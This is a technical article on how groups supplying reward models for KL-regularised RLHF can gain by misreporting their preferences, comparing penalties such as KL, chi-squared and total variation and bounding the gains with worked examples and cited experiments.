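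If the group reports honestly, the provider stops moving the policy away from π0 when the KL penalty for going further would exceed the added reward. The group does not bear that penalty, so it wants the provider to go further. If it reports a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0.5, it gets exactly the policy that an honest report would have produced at λ = 0.25, half the actual penalty weight. Adding a second group creates a conflict over which direction to move the policy, but the motive to push further remains.

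*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reaches a closely related result from the designer's side. It finds that using an unmodified reward model trained on users' preferences in KL-regularised alignment is suboptimal for those users, and that the best replacement has a threshold structure. The paper models the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward designer moves first and anticipates how the penalty will limit the optimiser's response. In tests that applied the method during text generation, the reshaped rewards consistently raised average reward, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the outputs as good as or better than the baselines' in 66% of comparisons on average. The designer reshapes the reward to help the users, without deceiving anyone, but a group that reports its own reward model can do the same reshaping before the provider sees it.

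### A limit in place of the penalty

A provider could instead set a hard limit on the KL divergence and maximise the weighted total of rewards within it. This removes the single group's motive to exaggerate. The set of permitted policies is the same whatever anyone reports, and an honest report makes the provider pick the permitted policy that the group values most, so no lie can improve the result. In the two-response example, let the limit be 0.111, the divergence that the honest report produced under the penalty. The group gets 0.866 whether it reports (1, 0.5) or (1, 0), because either report makes the provider shift probability to the better response until it reaches the limit.

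Providers already do something similar. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on how KL penalties fail when reward models err, notes that training often adjusts the penalty strength as it goes to keep the divergence near a target. If the lone group reports (1, 0) to such a provider, the divergence overshoots the target and λ rises from 0.5 to 1, which exactly undoes the exaggeration.

A limit does not settle conflicts between groups. Let τ be the penalty strength that just meets the limit. If group i raises its report for x, the direct effect is the same as before, with τ in place of λ. The change also moves the divergence, so the provider must adjust τ to return to the limit. Adjusting τ amounts to rescaling all of S, which moves the group's valuation in proportion to Cov(r_i, S) and the divergence in proportion to Var(S). With just enough rescaling to restore the limit, the group's valuation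 changes per unit of extra reported reward by

(w_i/τ) · π(x) · [ (r_i(x) − v_i) − b (S(x) − E_π[S]) ], where b = Cov(r_i, S)/Var(S).

The subtracted term removes the part of the group's preferences that is correlated with the total, S. A lone group's preferences are perfectly correlated with S, so the bracket is zero for every response. The same calculation for an overstated size gives Var(r_i)(1 − ρ²)/τ, where ρ is the correlation between r_i and S. A group gains almost nothing from slightly overstating its size if its rewards have a strong positive or negative correlation with S, because the extra weight then mostly rescales S, and the limit undoes the rescaling. The gain is nearly as large as under a penalty only if the group's rewards are almost uncorrelated with S. In the running example, with τ = 0.5, ρ² for group 1 is 0.015 when the weights are equal and 0.98 when group 2 has weight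 4.

A limit can also bring back the jumps of pure reward maximisation. Suppose the limit is 0.0046, the divergence that honest reports produce in the running example at λ = 0.5. Since A and C have equal totals, the provider can only move towards B or away from it. Small reductions in group 1's report for B change nothing, because B still has the highest total and the provider still moves as far towards it as the limit allows. Once the report falls below 0.3, B's total drops below the others and the provider moves away from it. Group 1's valuation then rises from 0.462 to 0.471, a gain of 0.009, which is a little over half of what the same lie produces under the penalty.

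### Groups may want the model to stay close

The case for exaggeration assumes that a group cares only about expected reward, which can be challenged. A hospital may also want the tuned assistant to stay close to the reference model because clinicians have already tested that model, or because the hospital does not fully trust its own reward model. A dislike of garbled answers is a weaker reason to doubt the assumption, because those answers should already have low rewards in r_i.

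Distrust of the reward model is a serious reason for caution. Gans gives an example with three responses of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, ranking the worst response slightly above the best. Average quality is 0.743 before training and falls towards 0.4 as λ shrinks to zero. Suppose a single group mistakes this reward model for its true preferences. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, the scores are about (0.97, 0.75, 1), and training on them at λ = 0.05 raises average quality to 0.862. If the group instead reports (0.875, 0, 1) to cancel more of the penalty, the average score under its reward model rises, but average quality drops to 0.734, below its level before training.

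Suppose each member of group i also wants the model to stay close to π0, and so subtracts γ_i · KL(π‖π0) from its expected reward. In the small-change formula, r_i(x) − (γ_i/λ) S(x) then replaces r_i(x), and its average replaces v_i. For a lone group of weight w that reports honestly, S is w times its reward function, so the new expression is r_i(x) multiplied by (1 − γ_i w/λ). If γ_i w equals λ, the group's own penalty accounts for all of the provider's, so the two have the same goal and honesty is the group's best report. In the two-response example with γ = 0.5, the group gets 0.810 from reporting truthfully and 0.776 from reporting (1, 0). A group still exaggerates if γ_i w is below λ, and understates its preferences to keep the model closer to π0 if γ_i w is above λ.

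Two groups that share the KL penalty still have an incentive to misreport. Suppose the two hospitals in the running example have equal weights and each subtracts 0.25 times the divergence from its utility, so that their penalties add up to the full λ of 0.5. The sum of their utilities then equals the provider's objective. Group 1's expression becomes half the difference between its rewards and group 2's, and it gains by raising its report for responses that it likes more than group 2 does, relative to the average. Its best report is now (1, 0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), and this report raises its utility from 0.461 to 0.471. Group 1 exaggerates less than before because its own utility now includes part of the divergence penalty.

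## What are the exact conditions, and do they hold for other penalties?

The KL divergence is one of several penalties that can keep a policy close to the reference model, and providers have reasons to try others. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cite earlier work in which a penalty combining KL with the chi-squared divergence was better at keeping a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. Changing the penalty also changes which misreports benefit the people who make them. Sun and colleagues prove their results on misreporting for a whole family of penalties.

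### The family of rules

Let u(x) = π(x)/π0(x) be the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of response x. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to this factor and averages the result over the reference model:

D_f(π‖π0) = Σ_x π0(x) f(u(x)), with f(1) = 0.

A welfare-maximising rule picks the policy that maximises Σ_i w_i v_i(π) − D_f(π‖π0), with the valuations computed from the reports. The penalty strength is part of f. Sun and colleagues give three examples:

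- f(u) = λ u ln u, the KL divergence
- f(u) = λ (u − 1)², the chi-squared divergence
- f(u) = λ |u − 1|, the total variation

With λ = 1, moving a two-response policy from 50/50 to 90/10 costs 0.37 under KL, 0.64 under chi-squared and 0.8 under total variation.

As under KL, if every response keeps some probability, the optimum satisfies the first-order condition

S(x) − f'(u(x)) = μ for every response x,

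where S(x) is the weighted total of the reports, μ is a constant and f'(u) is the marginal penalty, the cost of raising u slightly.

For some penalties, Sun and colleagues' assumption that every response keeps some probability follows from the shape of f. Wu and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the trained policy when f' is invertible and undefined at u = 0. KL, forward KL (the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped), the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and the mixture of KL and chi-squared all meet this condition. Under these penalties, f' falls without limit as u approaches 0, so removing a response's last bit of probability always lowers the training objective. Under chi-squared, f' falls only to −2λ, and a policy may give a response zero probability.

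### A group whose worst response is worth something

Theorem 4.2 in Sun and colleagues' paper covers two kinds of group. A group that values all responses equally has no incentive to misreport, since every policy is worth the same to it. A group with at least two different reward levels, all above 0, can do strictly better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever the other groups report.

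To construct the lie under the maximum rule, the proof lowers the group's report for its worst response y by a small ε and leaves everything else unchanged. The values after the lie are written π', u', S' and μ'.

1. *The probability of y falls.* Suppose it did not. Then f'(u'(y)) would be at least as high as before while S'(y) is lower, so μ' would have to be lower than μ. The totals of all other responses are unchanged, so a lower μ' means a higher marginal penalty and hence a higher probability for each of them. The probabilities would then sum to more than 1.
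2. *The probability of every other response rises.* Their totals have not changed, so their marginal penalties all shift by the same amount, μ − μ'. They therefore all move in the same direction, and since y has lost probability, that direction is up.
3. *The valuation rises.* All the probability that moved has left the group's worst response and gone to responses the group likes at least as much. Some of it has gone to the group's favourite, which it likes strictly more.

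Under the sum rule, the group has to give the ε to another response, and it chooses its favourite. The favourite's probability then rises, the worst response's falls, and the others all move in the same direction. The group gains whether the others fall or rise, because in the first case all the probability that moved went to the favourite, and in the second all of it came from the worst response.

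For example, suppose there is only one group, with true rewards (1, 0.7, 0.5) and weight 1, and the provider uses a KL penalty of strength 0.5 and a uniform reference model. If the group reports 0.4 instead of 0.5 for the last response, its valuation rises from 0.818 to 0.830.

The size of ε depends only on the group's own rewards, so the group can choose this lie without knowing anything about the others. The lie strictly dominates truthful reporting. However, the theorem puts no lower bound on the gain, which can be tiny when the other groups are much larger.

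### A group whose worst response is worth nothing

Both hospitals in the running example have a worst response worth 0, and so do the groups in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which rescale all rewards to run from 0 to 1. For such a group, the profitable direction of a lie depends on the trained policy. Theorem 4.3, which the appendix of the paper restates in detail as Theorem B.2, uses the function

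t(z) = Σ_x π0(x) · (r_i(z) − r_i(x)) / f''(u(x)),

where f'' is the rate at which the marginal penalty rises. The function compares response z with all the others, and a response counts for more if the penalty holds it in place less firmly. For a group with at least two reward levels and a worst reward of 0, the truth is not a best report in any of these situations:

- Under the maximum rule, some response z has a true reward strictly between 0 and 1 and t(z) is not 0. The group raises its report for z if t(z) is positive and lowers it if t(z) is negative.
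- Under the sum rule, some response z has a true reward strictly between 0 and 1 and t(z) is negative. The group moves a little reward from z to its favourite.
- Under the sum rule, some response z has a true reward below 1 and a positive t(z), and the group likes another response y no more than z but more than 0. In addition, f''(u(z))/π0(z) must be smaller than f''(u(y))/π0(y), which means that the probability of z responds more readily to a change in the total. The group moves a little reward from y to z.

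The sum rule needs the extra conditions because a group can raise its reported reward for one response only by lowering its reported rewards for others. A group that raises its reported reward for a well-liked response may lose more than it gains if that response is rare.

Theorem B.2 also requires f to be strongly convex, meaning that f'' never falls below some positive number. KL meets this condition over the values u(x) can take, but not over all u > 0 as the theorem literally requires, because its f''(u) = λ/u shrinks towards 0 as u grows. A probability cannot exceed 1, so u(x) cannot exceed 1/π0(x), and over that range f'' is at least λπ0(x). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) assumes strong convexity only over these attainable ratios for one of its own bounds, and that weaker assumption is enough here too.

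### What the function t measures

The first-order condition shows why the sign of t decides the direction of the lie. If the totals change by small amounts dS(x), then f''(u(x)) · dπ(x)/π0(x) = dS(x) − dμ. Writing c(x) = π0(x)/f''(u(x)), we get

dπ(x) = c(x) · (dS(x) − dμ).

So c(x) measures how readily the probability of x responds. The changes in probability must sum to zero, which fixes dμ as the average of dS with weights c. If group i raises its report for z by ε, its valuation changes by approximately

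ε · w_i · (c(z)/C) · t(z), where C = Σ_x c(x).

We can also write t(z) = C · (r_i(z) − m_i), where m_i is the average of the group's rewards with weights c(x). The group gains by raising its report for responses worth more than this benchmark and lowering it for responses worth less. Different penalties give different benchmarks:

| Penalty | f''(u) | Weight of x in the benchmark, up to a constant | Can a response lose all its probability? |
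|---|---|---|---|
| KL | λ/u | π(x) | no |
| Forward KL | λ/u² | π(x)²/π0(x) | no |
| Jensen-Shannon | λ/(u(1 + u)) | π(x)(1 + u(x)) | no |
| KL plus chi-squared | λ(1/u + 2) | π(x)/(1 + 2u(x)) | no |
| Chi-squared | 2λ | π0(x) | yes |

For KL, c(x) = π(x)/λ and t(z) = (r_i(z) − v_i)/λ, which gives the previous section's rule of comparing each response with the model's current average. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon give extra weight to responses that training has already made more common.

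One of Wu and colleagues' algorithms also uses the weights c(x) to choose which responses to show to human judges. It samples responses in proportion to c(x) because an error in the estimated reward does the most damage where the policy is most sensitive to the reward. Misreporting also has the most influence over these responses.

For the sum rule, moving ε from y to z changes the valuation by about

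ε · w_i · [c(z)t(z) − c(y)t(y)]/C.

This formula reproduces both sum-rule conditions of Theorem B.2 and also covers cases that neither condition does. In the running example, rescaled to the sum rule, group 1's rewards are about (0.714, 0.286, 0). Let group 2 have weight 4, with a KL penalty of strength 0.5. Under honest reporting, A has probability 0.026 and B has 0.294, and group 1 values the policy at 0.102. Group 1 values both A and B above 0.102, so the condition for a negative t does not apply. The condition for a positive t does not apply either, because A, which group 1 prefers, is less likely than B. But the bracket is positive if group 1 moves reward from A to B. Group 1 can therefore gain by naming its second choice as its favourite, as voters do under plurality rule when their favourite has no chance. If it reports (0, 1, 0), its valuation rises to 0.185.

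### Under chi-squared, the group can plan its lie in advance

Since f'' is constant under the chi-squared penalty, the benchmark is the average under the reference model, which no report can change:

t(z) = (r_i(z) − v_i(π0))/(2λ), where v_i(π0) = Σ_x π0(x) r_i(x).

This holds for large lies as well as small ones. The marginal penalty is 2λ(u − 1), so the first-order condition gives

π(x) = π0(x) · [1 + (S(x) − S̄)/(2λ)],

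where S̄ is the average of S under the reference model. Each probability is a straight-line function of the reports. Group i's valuation is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each group's report, and only one of them depends on its own:

(w_i/(2λ)) · Σ_x π0(x) · (r_i(x) − v_i(π0)) · r_i'(x).

Under the maximum rule, this term is largest when the group reports 1 for every response worth more than its reference average and 0 for every response worth less. As long as all probabilities stay positive, this is the group's best report whatever the others do. A hospital could work out this report from samples of the reference model before anyone else reported, whereas under KL it would need a model trained on something close to the final reports.

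In the running example, B is worth 0.4 to group 1, below its reference average of 0.467, so under a chi-squared penalty group 1 should always understate B. Suppose group 2 has weight 4 and the penalty strength is 2.5. The lie (1, 0, 0) then raises group 1's valuation from 0.364 to 0.365, while the lie (1, 1, 0) lowers it to 0.361. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, honest reports give group 1 a valuation of 0.292, and it should overstate B. When B loses probability, chi-squared divides it between A and C in proportion to the reference model, so half goes to A, group 1's favourite. KL divides it in proportion to the current policy, where C is more than three times as common as A.

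Requiring all probabilities to stay positive is a serious restriction. The formula for π(x) stays above 0 only if S̄ − S(x) is less than 2λ for every response. Because no group can report more than 1 for any response, a λ of at least half the total weight of all groups guarantees this. But the same λ prevents any response's probability from doubling. If a good answer appears once in a million samples before training, it will appear less than twice in a million afterwards, so few providers would pay for such training.

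At lower penalty strengths, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives the solution with a cut-off, which replaces the bracket with 0 wherever it would be negative and replaces S̄ with a new constant so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The benchmark then averages only over the responses that keep positive probability, and a group needs to know which these are. With λ = 0.5 and group 2 at weight 4, honest reports give A zero probability. Group 1's benchmark over B and C is 0.2, so it should now overstate B, and reporting (1, 1, 0) raises its valuation from 0.147 to 0.187. If group 1 had assumed that A would keep positive probability, it would have reported (1, 0, 0), which lowers its valuation to 0.12.

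### When the truth is still a best report

Theorem B.2 does not apply under the maximum rule if a group values every response at either 1 or 0, because there is no response in between to misreport. Such a group has no reason to misstate its rewards under KL, as the previous section showed. The same reasoning as in Theorem 4.2 shows that this also holds for every penalty in the family whose marginal penalty is strictly increasing.

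Let G be the set of responses that the group values at 1, so that the group's valuation is the total probability of G. Compared with the truth, a lie can only lower the totals of responses in G and raise the totals of responses outside it. If μ rises or stays the same, the marginal penalty of every response in G falls or stays the same, so its probability also falls or stays the same. If μ falls, every response outside G gains probability. Either way, the total probability of G does not rise.

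*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a different training method. In that paper, each group cares only about the probability of one favourite response and does best by naming it truthfully. The method as a whole is still not strategyproof, and the paper gives only a bound on what a group can gain by misreporting.

Under the sum rule, a group with all-or-nothing preferences can still gain by lying. A truthful group that approves of two responses reports 0.5 for each, but it may do better by reporting 1 for one and 0 for the other. Suppose the reference model gives the two approved responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and a rejected response 0.3. With one group of weight 1 and a KL penalty of strength 0.5, truthful reporting leads to an approved response 86% of the time. Reporting 1 for the more likely approved response raises this to 94%.

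Concentrating the budget on one approved response helps even if all three responses start out equally likely. The share of approved responses then rises from 84% to 89%, although a very small shift between the two approved responses has no first-order effect and Theorem B.2 does not apply. KL turns reported rewards into exponential multipliers, so one response with the whole budget gains more than two responses with half each gain together. Under chi-squared, the effect of a report is linear, so in this symmetric case truthful reporting does as well as any other division of the budget between the approved responses, provided that no response is dropped.

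The same reasoning gives the best report for any group under KL and the sum rule. With T(x) again as the other groups' weighted total and V as the group's highest achievable valuation, the best report maximises

Σ_x π0(x) · exp((T(x) + w_i r_i'(x))/λ) · (r_i(x) − V).

The group should report 0 for responses worth less than V. For the rest, the sum is convex in the reports, so it is largest when the whole budget goes to a single response. Reporting truthfully is therefore optimal only for a group that values exactly one response or is indifferent between all of them. In the running example with equal weights, group 1's best report under the sum rule is (1, 0, 0), which raises its valuation from 0.361 to 0.459.

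With graded preferences, the truth can also be a best report by coincidence. If group 1 valued B at exactly 0.5, its rewards would be (1, 0.5, 0) and its reference average would also be 0.5. Under the maximum rule and a chi-squared penalty strong enough to keep all responses, no report for B would change group 1's valuation, so the truth would be a best report whatever the others reported. Under a KL penalty, the coincidence would also depend on the others' reports.

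### Total variation is a counterexample to the theorem as stated

Sun and colleagues include total variation in their family of penalties, but Theorem 4.2 does not hold for it. Starting at the reference model, moving probability δ from y to x raises the penalty term by 2λδ and the weighted reward by δ · (S(x) − S(y)). The provider makes the move only if S(x) exceeds S(y) by more than 2λ. These totals cannot differ by more than the groups' combined weight, so if λ exceeds half that weight, the policy stays at π0 whatever anyone reports.

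Suppose a group has true rewards (1, 0.7, 0.5). Its worst response is worth more than 0 and it has three reward levels, so Theorem 4.2 implies that some misreport is strictly better for it than the truth. But no report changes the policy, so truthful reporting does as well as any other report. The assumption that every response keeps some probability does not exclude this case, because the policy stays equal to the reference model, which gives every response some probability.

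The proof fails without a further condition on f, because it infers how a probability moves from how its marginal penalty moves. The theorem holds once we require f to be differentiable with a strictly increasing f', as it is for KL and chi-squared. Total variation violates this condition because it has a kink at u = 1, where the marginal penalty can take any value between −λ and λ, so a total can change without moving the policy. Away from the kink, f' is flat, so responses with the same marginal penalty can have quite different ratios. Pure reward maximisation is the extreme case, since f' is 0 everywhere.

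With a weaker total variation penalty, the policy can jump again, as it does under pure reward maximisation. Suppose group 1 has 11 members, group 2 has 10, and λ is 1. Honest reports give totals of 11 for A, 11.4 for B and 10 for C. No two totals differ by more than 2, so the policy stays at the reference model, which group 1 values at 0.467. If group 1 instead reports (1, 0, 0), the totals become 11, 7 and 10. A now leads B by 4, so all of B's probability moves to A, while C keeps its probability of one third because A leads it by only 1. Group 1's valuation rises to 0.667.

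The following table compares the objectives under the maximum rule for a group with a favourite worth 1 and a worst response worth 0.

| Objective | When lying pays | Direction of the lie | What the group has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reward maximisation | Its report can make a response it prefers win | Up or down, depending on which responses are in contention | The others' totals, at least for the leading responses |
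| KL penalty | Some reward between 0 and 1 differs from its average under the trained policy | Up for responses above that average, down for those below | Its average reward under the trained policy |
| Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, or KL plus chi-squared | Some reward between 0 and 1 differs from the benchmark m_i | Up above the benchmark, down below it | The trained policy and the reference model |
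| Chi-squared, all responses kept | Some reward between 0 and 1 differs from its average under the reference model | Up above that average, down below it | The reference model |
| Chi-squared, some responses dropped | A surviving response has a reward between 0 and 1 that differs from the survivors' average, or a larger lie changes which responses survive | For small lies, up above the survivors' average and down below it | The reference model and which responses survive |
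| Total variation, λ above half the combined weight | Never | None | Nothing |
| Total variation, smaller λ | Its report can push a difference in totals across 2λ in its favour | Up or down, depending on which differences are close to 2λ | The others' totals |

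## How large are the gains, and who loses?

Under a KL penalty, a group can nearly always gain by exaggerating, but the gain may be small. In the running example with equal weights and λ = 0.5, group 1 gains only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio of a group's weight to the penalty strength limits the gain, and a first version of this bound comes from research on privacy.

### A ceiling from differential privacy

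Differential privacy is a standard for protecting people whose data go into a computation. An algorithm meets the standard at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that this property limits the incentive to lie, because a participant with little influence on the outcome has little to gain from a false report. The standard tool is the exponential mechanism, which picks each output with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) that the KL-regularised policy is the same mechanism with the reference model as an extra factor, and they prove that the privacy guarantee holds for any reference model.

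The result applies to misreporting if a group's whole report is treated as one person's data. When group i replaces one admissible report with another, its reported reward for any response changes by at most 1. The term π0(x) exp(S(x)/λ) and the sum Z that normalizes the probabilities therefore each change by a factor of at most exp(w_i/λ). In the worst case they change in opposite directions, so no probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(2w_i/λ). Since rewards are never negative, the same limit applies to the group's valuation.

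If w_i/λ is 0.05, the factor is 1.105, so a group that values the honest policy at 0.5 cannot raise its valuation above 0.553. In the running example with λ = 0.5, w_i/λ is 2 and the factor is about 55, which sets no limit because a valuation can never exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee covers a single sampled response and weakens as someone draws more. This does not affect the upper limit on gains from lying, because a valuation is the expected reward of one response, however many a hospital draws.

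### Two tighter ceilings

The privacy argument covers any two reports, and comparing only the truth with the best lie gives a lower ceiling. Under the maximum rule, the best report raises every reward above a cut-off V to 1 and lowers every reward below it to 0, where V is the group's highest achievable valuation. It therefore raises rewards by at most 1 − V and lowers them by at most V. The largest rise and the largest cut add up to at most 1, whereas the privacy argument allows for 2, so the ceiling on the factor is exp(w_i/λ).

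It is also possible to limit the absolute gain. Suppose the group moves its report gradually from the truth r_i to a lie r_i'. By the covariance formula used earlier for inflated group sizes, its valuation changes at each point at the rate

(w_i/λ) · Cov(r_i, r_i' − r_i) = (w_i/λ) · [Cov(r_i, r_i') − Var(r_i)],

where the policy at that point determines the covariance and the variance. Let σ be the standard deviation of r_i. The reported rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1/2 and the covariance is at most σ/2. The bracket is then at most σ/2 − σ², which is never more than 1/16. This holds all the way from the truth to the lie, so

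gain from misreporting rewards ≤ w_i/(16λ).

A lone group can come very close to this ceiling. For example, with λ = 10, weight 1 and two equally likely responses truly worth 1 and 0.5, a group that reports (1, 0) gains 0.00624, compared with a ceiling of 0.00625. A group can gain more by overstating its size. The variance of its rewards is at most 1/4, so a group that claims twice its true size can gain up to w_i/(4λ).

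The next table compares the ceilings with the actual gains in the running example. Group 1 has weight 1 and uses its best lie throughout.

| λ | Privacy factor exp(2/λ) | Ceiling 1/(16λ) | Group 1's gain, equal weights | Group 2's loss, equal weights | Group 1's gain, group 2 at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.105 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
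| 0.5 | 54.6 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | about 485 million | 0.625 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0.048 |

Weakening the penalty has the same effect on the gain as training for longer. With equal weights the gain keeps growing, but when group 2 has weight 4 it peaks at about 0.11 near λ = 0.3 and then falls towards zero.

### Is a realistic penalty strong or weak?

The size of the gains depends on how far the provider wants training to move the model. A published value of λ is not enough to determine this, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. If every group values one response at 1 and another at 0, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(W/λ), where W is the combined weight of all groups. A provider that wants this factor to be 100 needs W/λ to be about 4.6.

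With two equal groups, w_i/λ is then 2.3 for each, and the gain is at most 0.14. To bring w_i/λ down to 0.05 at the same penalty, the provider would need more than 90 equal groups. To reach 0.05 with only two groups, it would need a penalty so strong that training would raise the odds of an answer both groups love over one both reject by only about 10%, which would hardly justify the training. A handful of hospitals sharing an assistant is therefore probably in the range where the privacy bound is useless.

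Bounds for other training methods can be loose too. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that, under its method, a group that misreports can raise the probability of its favourite response to at most (1 + s)/2, where s is the group's share of the population. For a group with a tenth of the population, this bound is 55%.

### One group's gain and the others' loss

In the table, group 2 loses exactly twice what group 1 gains when the weights are equal. Group 1's lie moves probability from B to A and C in equal shares. For each unit moved, group 1 gives up 0.4 and gets 0.5 on average, while group 2 gives up 0.7 and gets 0.5.

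The ratio of the other group's loss to the misreporting group's gain can be much larger when the misreporting group is nearly indifferent between the responses. Suppose group 1 values two responses at 1 and 0.95, group 2 values them at 0 and 1, both groups have weight 1, and λ is 0.5 with a uniform reference model. If both groups report honestly, the model gives the second response 87% of the time. If group 1 instead reports (1, 0), this drops to 50%. Group 1 gains 0.018 and group 2 loses 0.37, about twenty times as much.

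Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a more extreme result for a method that learns from several people's comparisons. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can reduce average welfare to almost nothing when the best policy would have achieved a high level. In their example, one person disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about. Because the example is constructed as a worst case, it doesn't show how large a typical loss would be.

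Some lies do not harm the other groups. The policy trained on honest reports maximises the weighted valuations minus the penalty, so any lie that changes the policy must lower that objective. But the loss can fall entirely on the penalty term, as it does when a lone group exaggerates.

### When both groups lie

So far, only one group has lied. With λ = 0.5 and equal weights, group 1's best reply to an honest group 2 is (1, 0, 0), and group 2's best reply to an honest group 1 is (0, 1, 1). The table lists group 1's valuation, then group 2's, with their total in brackets.

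| | Group 2 is honest | Group 2 reports (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is honest | 0.462, 0.576 (1.038) | 0.447, 0.605 (1.053) |
| Group 1 reports (1, 0, 0) | 0.478, 0.543 (1.022) | 0.467, 0.567 (1.033) |

Each group does better by lying whether or not the other one lies. When both lie, neither can do better by switching to another report, including reports that are not in the table. As under pure reward maximisation, the two lies cancel out and leave the policy at the reference model, so the two hospitals have paid for a training run that did not change the model.

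Group 1 is slightly better off when both groups lie than when both tell the truth, so only group 2 would want to enforce honesty. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual honesty. Mutual lying lowers total valuation by just 0.005. The loss is larger under weaker penalties because the honest total rises to 1.058 at λ = 0.1 and 1.1 with no penalty, while the total under mutual lying stays at 1.033.

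When both groups lie, both valuations can rise. Suppose both groups value the compromise B at 0.6, with rewards (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1). Each does best by overstating B. When both do, B's probability rises from 43% to 79% and each group's valuation from 0.543 to 0.579. The KL divergence from the reference model also rises, from 0.02 to 0.43. If the provider set the penalty to protect against errors in the reward models, the groups have unintentionally removed most of that protection.

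### A simulation with random preferences

Sun and colleagues measured the gain in a synthetic game with five groups and ten outcomes. They drew each group's rewards at random between 0 and 1, normalised them, and drew the group sizes from 1 to 10. Group 1 used the sum-rule lie from the proof of Theorem 4.2, moving an amount ε of reported reward from its worst outcome to its favourite, while the other four groups stayed truthful. They averaged the results over 100,000 random games.

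| ε | Change in group 1's valuation | Change in its utility after payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.0011 | −0.00001 |
| 0.01 | +0.0087 | −0.0008 |
| 0.1 | +0.0182 | −0.0056 |

The last column includes a payment by each group that grows with the harm its report does to the others. For small lies, doubling ε roughly doubles the gain in valuation but quadruples the loss in utility. Theory predicts both patterns. The truth is not a best report without payments, so a small lie brings a gain proportional to its size. Payments make the truth a best report, so small departures from it reduce utility only slightly.

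The gain levels off for large ε, rising only from 0.0180 at ε = 0.05 to 0.0182 at ε = 0.1. This is probably because a reported reward cannot go below zero, which limits how much reward the group can move. When ten random rewards are rescaled to sum to 1, the smallest is about 0.02 on average.

The gain looks modest. If the valuations count every group member, as in the paper's other tables, an average group of 5.5 members would start with a valuation of about 0.55 under a uniform reference model, and the largest gain would be around 3% of that. But the simulation probably understates what a well-informed group could gain, because the simulated lie only shifts reward between two outcomes, while the best lie under a KL penalty and the sum rule puts the whole budget on one outcome.

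### Experiments with a language model

For a more realistic test, Sun and colleagues used the language model LLaMA2-7B in two games. In one, the first group cared about harmless answers and the second about humorous ones. In the other, the model summarised Reddit posts, and the first group cared about faithfulness and the second about overall quality. The group sizes were (3, 7), (5, 5) or (7, 3).

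Fully training a new model for every combination of reports would have taken a lot of compute, so the experiments trained one model on each reward and blended the models' parameters in various proportions. The provider then chose the blend that scored highest on the KL-regularised objective.

Group 1 could lie by claiming α times its true size or by reporting βr_1 + (1 − β)r_2, which subtracts part of the other group's reward from its own when β is above 1. In both games, valuation rose with α and β, but with payments, truthful reporting gave the highest utility. The paper plots these results as curves and does not state the penalty strength.

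The second lie is less different from the first than it appears. With two groups, the weighted total becomes

βw_1 r_1 + (w_2 − (β − 1)w_1) r_2.

So the group increases its own weight and reduces the other group's. With sizes of 5 and 5, β = 2 has the same effect as sizes of 10 and 0, which removes the second group from training. Such a report would normally break the paper's rule that rewards must not be negative. For instance, the report equals 1 − β wherever r_1 is 0 and r_2 is 1. A provider that enforced the rule would reject or rescale the report.

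Both lies therefore move the outcome along a single line between a model trained for one group and a model trained for the other. Testing them cannot show the effects of the more selective lies described in earlier sections, such as overstating one compromise answer and understating another.

### Three groups, and jumps in the results

The paper's appendix gives numbers for games with three groups, which care about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Sun and colleagues simulated these games from another paper's published results. In the table, valuations count all of group 1's true members, and welfare is the total for all three groups.

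| True sizes | Group 1's lie | Its valuation, honest → lying | Welfare | Its utility with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | claims 4.5 members | 2.66 → 3.00 | 3.08 → 3.00 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 3 | claims 6 members | 1.05 → 1.05 | 6.94 → 6.94 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| 4, 5, 3 | claims 8 members | 1.05 → 3.54 | 6.94 → 4.68 | 0.43 → −1.83 |
| 4, 5, 3 | claims 12 members | 1.05 → 4.00 | 6.94 → 4.00 | 0.43 → −2.51 |
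| 3, 1, 4 | β = 2 | 0.79 → 2.66 | 5.37 → 3.54 | 0.79 → −1.04 |

These gains are much larger than those in the synthetic game. In the second game, group 1 more than triples its valuation by claiming 8 members instead of 4, and total welfare falls by a third. Claiming 6 members has no effect.

Such jumps are typical of pure reward maximisation, and the printed numbers suggest that this is in effect what the simulation used. Dividing the valuations by the group sizes and solving for the unknown values gives the same four models again and again:

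| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A provider that picks whichever of these four has the highest weighted total, without subtracting a penalty, makes the same choice as the paper's provider for all twelve reported sizes in the games with true sizes (3, 2, 1) and (4, 5, 3). The welfare figures also match to within rounding. According to the appendix, its settings follow the main experiments, which use a KL penalty, but the numbers show no sign of one.

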